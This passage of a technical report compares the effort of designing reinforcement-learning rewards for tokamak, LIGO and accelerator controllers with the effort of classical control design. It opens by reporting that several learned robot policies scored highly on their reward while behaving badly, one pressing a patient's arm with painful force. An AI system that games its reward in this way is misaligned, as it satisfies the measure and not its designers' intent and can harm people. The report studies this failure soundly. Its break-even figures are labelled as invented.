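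The search improved a score that a person had written, and some policies scored well while behaving badly. Two members of the team rated videos of the robots. Nine of 67 learned policies for a humanoid robot scored more than 75% on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. Two hand-scripted policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable scores. A robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters from the team are a small panel, but the measured force and the backwards hopping depend little on their judgment.

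*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tests whether the search recovers the benchmark's human-designed reward. It measures the distance between that reward and the best one from each round, on a scale where 0 means that both have the same best policies. Over five rounds, the distance mostly stayed flat or grew slightly. It also hardly predicted how well the policies performed, so very different formulas can evidently train equally good policies.

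*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-language model to watch the robot and describe what each policy does wrong. It keeps every reward, policy and outcome in a tree, including the failures, so the program can return to an earlier reward when a change makes things worse. The paper compares ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks and also runs a trotting policy on a real four-legged robot. People preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons. On measures computed from the simulator, it came first at trotting, but two rivals beat it when a simulated four-legged robot had to creep like a spider or walk sideways like a crab. At creeping, one of them scored 54% to ROOT's 36%.

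### What people still supply

These programs largely remove hand design of the reward formula on simulated robots, but not of the other design inputs.

| Design input | What programs can now choose | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward components, combiner and weights | The whole formula | The task description and the measure of success |
| Observations | LIMEN, by Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), searches for a reward and a set of observations together | The signals to choose from |
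| Simulator settings | DrEureka (2024) has a language model write the ranges for randomised parameters | The simulator itself |
| Action limits and terminations | Nothing in the 14 methods | All of it |
| Training | In some methods, whether to start from an earlier policy | The algorithm, its settings and the computing budget |

LIMEN was not among the six methods in the comparison, so there is less evidence about how well a search over observations works across tasks. Even the written task description needs checking. When people watched the videos, the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers found that some of their own descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera angles hid the outcome from the model judging it.

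No published controller for a tokamak, a gravitational-wave detector or an accelerator appears to use a reward written by a language model. The closest work is by Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, who used language models to adjust an accelerator's magnets directly.

Computing time explains this only in part. A search that trains 40 policies would take about a day on one graphics card with the fast plasma model that Guo and colleagues built for EXL-50U. At the DIII-D team's speed it would take 40 days on one processor, but the team made several hundred preliminary runs, far more than the 40 such a search needs. With the 2022 TCV set-up, the search would need between 550 and 1,600 years of simulator time.

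Choosing the measure of success is the harder part of automating reward design. A program has to score the policy after every training run, which in practice means scoring it in simulation. In the 2023 holding test on TCV, a program would therefore have chosen the strict reward, which did best in simulation but not on the machine. Similarly, if a search for LIGO had used a success measure that left out the high frequencies, as LIGO's reward at first did, it would have ranked policies that were noisy there near the top. Buchli and colleagues caught the problem because they examined the policies' behaviour outside the bands that the reward covered.

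## Whether the effort rivals designing a classical controller

Inspecting spectra, repairing a reward and retraining all take people's time. Judging whether RL takes less time than classical design also requires counting the team's other manual work. The table compares six published controllers.

| | TCV, 2022 | DIII-D shape, 2025 | DIII-D tearing, 2024 | EAST, simulated, 2026 | LIGO, 2024 | ARES, 2022 |
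|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward components | Chosen from 18 kinds | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Combiner | Smooth maximum or geometric mean | Smooth minimum | Threshold | Smooth minimum plus a bonus | Product | Logarithm of a weighted average |
| Observations | 92 raw measurements and the targets | 69 to 94 magnetic sensors and the coil currents | Five reconstructed profiles | 109 values, some reconstructed | One second of tilt errors and commands | 13 beam and magnet values |
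| Actions and their limits | 19 voltages, with limits in the reward | 18 coils, with limits in the simulator | Beam power and shape, within set ranges | Current changes in nine coil groups and gas supply, within supply limits | One torque, capped at 2,700 counts | Five magnet changes, each up to a tenth of the range |
| Terminations | Coil currents, distance from target, safety factor | Plasma 16 cm off target | None needed | Ten limits, and loss of equilibrium | Large tilt error | Step limit |
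| Simulator work | Equation solver, fitted sensors and power supplies | Equation solver, models of choppers and shared bus | Network trained on 8,505 discharges | Equation solver with heat and particle transport | Linear model measured on the interferometer | Purpose-built fast simulator |
| Training | 5,000 simulators, 1 to 3 days | 50 simulators, under a day | One-step examples from the network | 50 simulators, 4 million steps | 50 simulators | 6 million steps, 14 hours at first |
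| Classical parts kept | Plasma formation and early control | Probably plasma current control | Shape, safety factor and torque control | Vertical stabilisation | Slow control and all other loops | Starting magnet pattern |
| What the team writes about effort | Less design work for new shapes | Several hundred preliminary runs (2026 follow-up) | No need to teach it all the physics | No tuning for each scenario | Automatic once a plant model exists | Needs experts in RL and in accelerators |

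Every team chose the sensors, limits and training conditions by hand, needed a model of its own machine, and kept something from classical practice.

The rewards range from one component to eleven, but when a reward is short, the expert knowledge is usually elsewhere in the design. The two-part reward for avoiding tearing modes relies on a predictor trained on a decade of discharges. The three-component reward for DIII-D leaves out the power supplies because the simulator models them. On ARES, a single logarithm was enough once Kaiser had chosen the ranges for the unknown beam and misalignments.

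### Three claims of saved effort

Degrave and colleagues claim "a notable reduction in design effort" for producing new plasma configurations. The claim is about adding a shape once the system exists. It is plausible because one training set-up produced all their single-plasma shapes with minor changes to the reward, whereas the classical approach needs new feedforward currents, and often new gains, for each shape. They add that the single network needs no separate real-time reconstruction of the plasma.

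The RL team timed neither method, but it was in a good position to compare the two. Four of the five people who published a classical position and shape controller for TCV in 2017 (Coda, Felici, Galperti and Moret) also co-authored the RL paper.

Tracey and colleagues write that classical design can be time-consuming "in researcher and experimental time", especially for new kinds of plasma. The experimental time matters because many research groups share a tokamak. An engineer who tunes gains between discharges uses some of that time, while an RL team does most of its tuning in simulation. The TCV policies ran without adjustment on the machine, although the team still needed discharges to learn which policies worked.

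Buchli and colleagues make a stronger claim for LIGO: once a measured model of the plant exists, "we can fully automate the control design". They contrast this with the existing practice of cautious manual tuning, which is laborious and hard to adapt when the ground becomes noisier or the mirrors absorb more heat. Their evidence is that they used the same learning set-up for the three-mirror cavity at Caltech and the 4 km arms at Livingston, changing only the reward and the simulation.

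Most of the design work is in those two changes, however. "Fully" accurately describes the step from a finished reward and model to a trained policy. Before that step, people had to derive the targets, choose the filters and set the length of the policy's history. Afterward, they picked and tested a policy, and when some policies added noise above the signal band, someone had to notice and write another reward component.

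Adishchev and colleagues propose to eliminate the work for each new task. They say planners of a tokamak discharge now propose target curves, retune the controller, simulate the result and repeat. Small changes often lose the plasma or hit a coil limit, and each failure uses up a simulation and has to be diagnosed by hand. With their policy, the planner writes targets such as a current of 300 kA in 0.6 s, and one simulation produces the discharge.

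Training took about four million simulated steps of 1 ms, a little over an hour of plasma time. The team then ran the same policy on 1,024 scenarios without tuning it between them. Of the six cases, this best demonstrates that extra tasks can take little added effort, but only in simulation and within the ranges used in training: currents of 200 to 350 kA and plasmas with two X-points. Adishchev and colleagues consider the control good enough for planning discharges but not for running them. Planning a plasma with a single X-point would probably require a new policy and new reward components, since the present reward depends on the balance between two.

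### Where the effort goes instead

In their discussion, Degrave and colleagues list seven advances the TCV result required. Four concern the simulation: an accurate and numerically robust simulator, a good compromise between accuracy and speed, a model of the sensors and actuators fitted to the hardware, and realistic variation in operating conditions. Two concern the learning method, and the last is a process for turning the network into code that runs fast enough for the machine. The reward is not on the list, although Felici mentioned in a talk that designing it involved trial and error.

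The simulator, FGE, alone represents years of work. Degrave and colleagues cite the 2021 doctoral thesis of their co-author Francesco Carpanese as its source. Not all of that work should count as effort spent on RL, because tokamak laboratories also use such solvers to analyse experiments and design classical controllers. Degrave and colleagues note that engineers routinely design controllers from the same equations, and that a new tokamak's designers will already have most of the data needed to simulate it.

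The LIGO paper has an unusually informative statement of who did what:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Developing the physics simulations | 14 |
| Connecting the simulations to the learning framework | 9 |
| Developing the learning framework and running the learning experiments | 7 |
| Building the real-time interface for the network | 4 |
| Connecting the network to the control system and running experiments | 7 |
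| Building tools to prepare the data | 8 |
| Analysing the data | 6 |

Twice as many people worked on the simulations as on the learning, though many appear in several rows and a headcount is a poor measure of hours. The interface work included a program that translates the network into C code, which LIGO's control computers load as part of their operating system. A classical linear controller would not need that step, because LIGO's system already runs such controllers.

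Much of the remaining work closely resembles work in classical design. The TCV team generated target shapes with FBT, a 1988 code that Tracey and colleagues also cite as a tool for computing feedforward currents in the classical method. So a physicist specifies a new shape in the same program with either method. The classical engineer then tunes gains for that shape, while the RL designer adjusts reference values and retrains.

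The number of hand-set values doesn't clearly favour RL either. The EAST reward has ten margins and its termination rules have nine numerical thresholds, while PID loops for the policy's ten outputs would have thirty gains in total. LIGO's reward has 23 numbers for a single output. As at LIGO, the numbers in a reward are usually easier to choose than gains, because a physicist can interpret a margin in centimetres directly but needs a model of the loop to interpret a gain. However, an engineer sees the effect of a new gain at once, and has to train the policy again to see the effect of a new margin.

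Degrave and colleagues also suggest that the team on a new tokamak could adopt their method quickly and skip today's complex chain of controllers. This seems only partly right, because the method requires a classical controller to start the plasma and, on some machines, a fallback. The team would save the work on the most elaborate shape controllers but would still have to build and commission part of the classical system.

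Some proposed improvements would bring back more of the engineering work of classical control. Tracey and colleagues suggest feeding the output of real-time plasma estimators into the policy to reduce the difference between the simulation and the real machine. The 2022 design avoided those estimators, which was one of the ways it was claimed to save effort.

### Recht's objections

*An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a series of blog posts by an optimisation researcher at Berkeley, recommends the linear-quadratic regulator as a baseline for testing RL and argues that simple methods solve benchmark tasks that look complex. The relevant test of effort is whether a method requiring less work would have done the same job.

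Comparisons with classical controllers give mixed results, and the 2022 TCV paper includes none. At LIGO, optimised linear controllers performed about as well as the RL policies in simulation, but the team judged the linear controllers unsafe to run. On EXL-50U, a linear-quadratic regulator with an integral term beat the plain RL policy in simulation but lost to the RL policy that also had an integral term. The isoflux controller, which engineers had already spent an unknown amount of time tuning, beat the 2026 DIII-D policy in simulation.

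In his newsletter, Recht raises a more general objection to optimal control, the family of methods in which a designer writes a cost and an algorithm minimises it. Buchli and colleagues state their RL problem in this form. Recht argues that controllers will be fragile unless designers write everything they might care about into the cost, the constraints or the solution method. In his view, robustness comes from engineering expertise and "years of hard work in simulation and pilot programs".

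The RL teams' experience mostly supports him. At LIGO, for example, the designers cared about the missing high-frequency component but had not written it down. For robustness, Buchli and colleagues relied on simulated disturbances and a trial on the Caltech prototype instead of a mathematical guarantee. Writing from the RL side, Kaiser and colleagues similarly advised against using RL for accelerator tasks that come up only a few times.

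But this objection applies equally to classical optimal design, including the linear-quadratic regulator that Recht recommends as a baseline. It is a stronger reason to distrust any claim that an algorithm has replaced the engineer than to prefer one algorithm over another.

The TCV paper partly answers this objection by showing that a designer can leave something important out of the reward if neglecting it lowers the score in simulation. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only position and current, the policy produced a stable plasma shape that the reward did not specify. Sticking power supplies, however, did not lower the score in simulation until the designers added a penalty for sticking to the reward.

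Recht also contrasts PID control, which works when the engineer knows little about the plant, with optimal control, which needs a detailed specification. If he is right, RL should require the least extra work where a good model exists. The six cases roughly fit this. The equations for a tokamak's magnetic fields are well established, and the TCV policies worked on the machine without retuning. On ARES, where the policy observes few of the quantities that determine the result, many early policies failed on the machine. The comparison is rough because the teams also differed in size, budget and experience.

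### Hours, runs and discarded rewards

The papers on TCV, LIGO and the simulated EAST do not report person-hours or how many rewards the designers discarded, and Kaiser and colleagues do not report hours for ARES. The closest figure is the "several hundred preliminary training runs" that Sorokin and colleagues report for DIII-D, which includes runs for every purpose. That count is not enough to estimate the hours of work. For illustration, 300 runs would take one person about two weeks at 15 minutes of attention each, but about four months if the person spent two hours on each run setting it up, watching the plasma and deciding what to change.

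The evidence on classical effort is better for LIGO than for tokamaks. Caltech estimates weeks to months of work for one loop. Buchli and colleagues remark that reducing control noise took years of hard commissioning work, but those years covered many noise sources and loops, so they don't show the effort needed for one controller. Engineers also tried classical optimal control, which improved modestly on placing the poles by hand.

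Andric expected a few experts to need a few months for a first demonstration of the RL method at Virgo. If that means three people for three months, it is nine person-months, probably more than a classical engineer would spend on one loop by the Caltech estimate. But the nine person-months include setting up the method at a new observatory.

The tokamak papers mostly describe the effort of classical controller design without quantifying it. Degrave and colleagues call it substantial, and Physics World calls it significant. Only Guo and colleagues give a figure, days to weeks for PID tuning, which they compare with a single training run.

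Engineers had already controlled snowflake plasmas with classical controllers on both DIII-D and TCV. The TCV papers cite a snowflake controller for DIII-D from 2018 and one for TCV from 2019, two years after the general TCV shape controller. That gap doesn't measure design time, because the same people were doing other work and papers appear long after experiments. Still, the RL snowflake of 2022 was a second solution to a problem the laboratory had already studied, so the RL team could use the existing targets and knowledge of what could go wrong without extra work.

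The Swiss cyclotron is the only case with timings for people, and RL looks slower there. Operators changed a configuration in minutes, while RL needed hours of training for each one. The policy was useful because it corrected drift overnight, which an operator would otherwise have had to do repeatedly.

### The break-even number of tasks

These disagreements are easier to settle if we separate fixed effort from effort per task. For RL, the fixed effort includes building the simulator, the learning framework, the real-time interface and the first reward that works. Each new task needs targets, a starting state, some reward adjustment, training and tests. For classical control, the fixed effort includes the basic loops and the reconstruction code, and each task needs feedforward currents, gains and trials on the machine.

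Let $F$ be the fixed effort and $m$ the effort per task, both in person-months. The total for $n$ tasks is $F + nm$ for either method. Setting the two totals equal gives

$$F_{\text{RL}} + n\,m_{\text{RL}} = F_{\text{classical}} + n\,m_{\text{classical}},$$

and solving for $n$ gives the break-even number:

$$n = \frac{F_{\text{RL}} - F_{\text{classical}}}{m_{\text{classical}} - m_{\text{RL}}}.$$

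No published paper supplies these four numbers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose RL needs 24 person-months of fixed work and 0.25 per task, and classical control needs 6 and 1.25. Then

$$n = \frac{24 - 6}{1.25 - 0.25} = 18.$$

At 18 tasks, both methods cost 28.5 person-months. For six tasks, RL costs 25.5 and classical control 13.5. For 40 tasks, RL costs 34 and classical control 56. The break-even point moves a long way when one assumption changes:

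| Change to the invented figures | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| A usable simulator already exists, so RL's fixed effort is 12 | 6 |
| Classical design needs the same simulator, so its fixed effort is 18 | 6 |
| Each task needs more reward tuning, 0.75 person-months | 36 |
| An experienced team needs only 0.5 person-months per classical design | 72 |
| A new task takes as much work with RL as with classical control | Never |

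The second and third rows give the same answer because only the difference in fixed effort matters. This explains much of the disagreement between advocates and critics, since the break-even point is low for a group that already has a simulator, as EPFL did, and high for a group that would have to write one.

Cutting RL's effort per task from 0.25 to zero, as the EAST proposal aims to do, would lower the break-even number only from 18 to about 14, whereas halving RL's fixed effort would lower it to 6. A policy that covers many scenarios is therefore worth the effort mainly for a laboratory that plans many discharges, which is the use Adishchev and colleagues have in mind.

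The answer also depends on what counts as a task. On TCV, it is a new plasma configuration, and the 2022 paper covers about half a dozen. Each of the 2025 DIII-D policies held one shape, with one set of sensors and one arrangement of power supplies, so replacing a sensor or rearranging the supplies could create a new task. At LIGO, a task is one loop. Each of the four mirrors that form the arms has one loop for tilting up and down and another for turning from side to side, which makes eight loops per site, or 16 for the two American sites. With the invented figures, 16 tasks would be slightly too few to offset the fixed effort.

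The LIGO project did not need all of that effort, though, because its policies use the same learning algorithm as TCV's and its team included people who had already run RL on a tokamak. Someone still has to measure the plant for every loop, but a classical designer who works from a model needs the same measurement, so it does not affect the difference in effort per task.

The formula assumes that both methods can reach the same result. That may not hold at Livingston, where Buchli and colleagues write that further gains by traditional methods are increasingly hard to achieve. If no classical design could meet the noise target, RL would be worth the fixed effort it requires, even for a single loop. But the optimised linear controllers came close to the policies in simulation, so a classical design might meet the target if someone spent the time to make such a controller safe to run.
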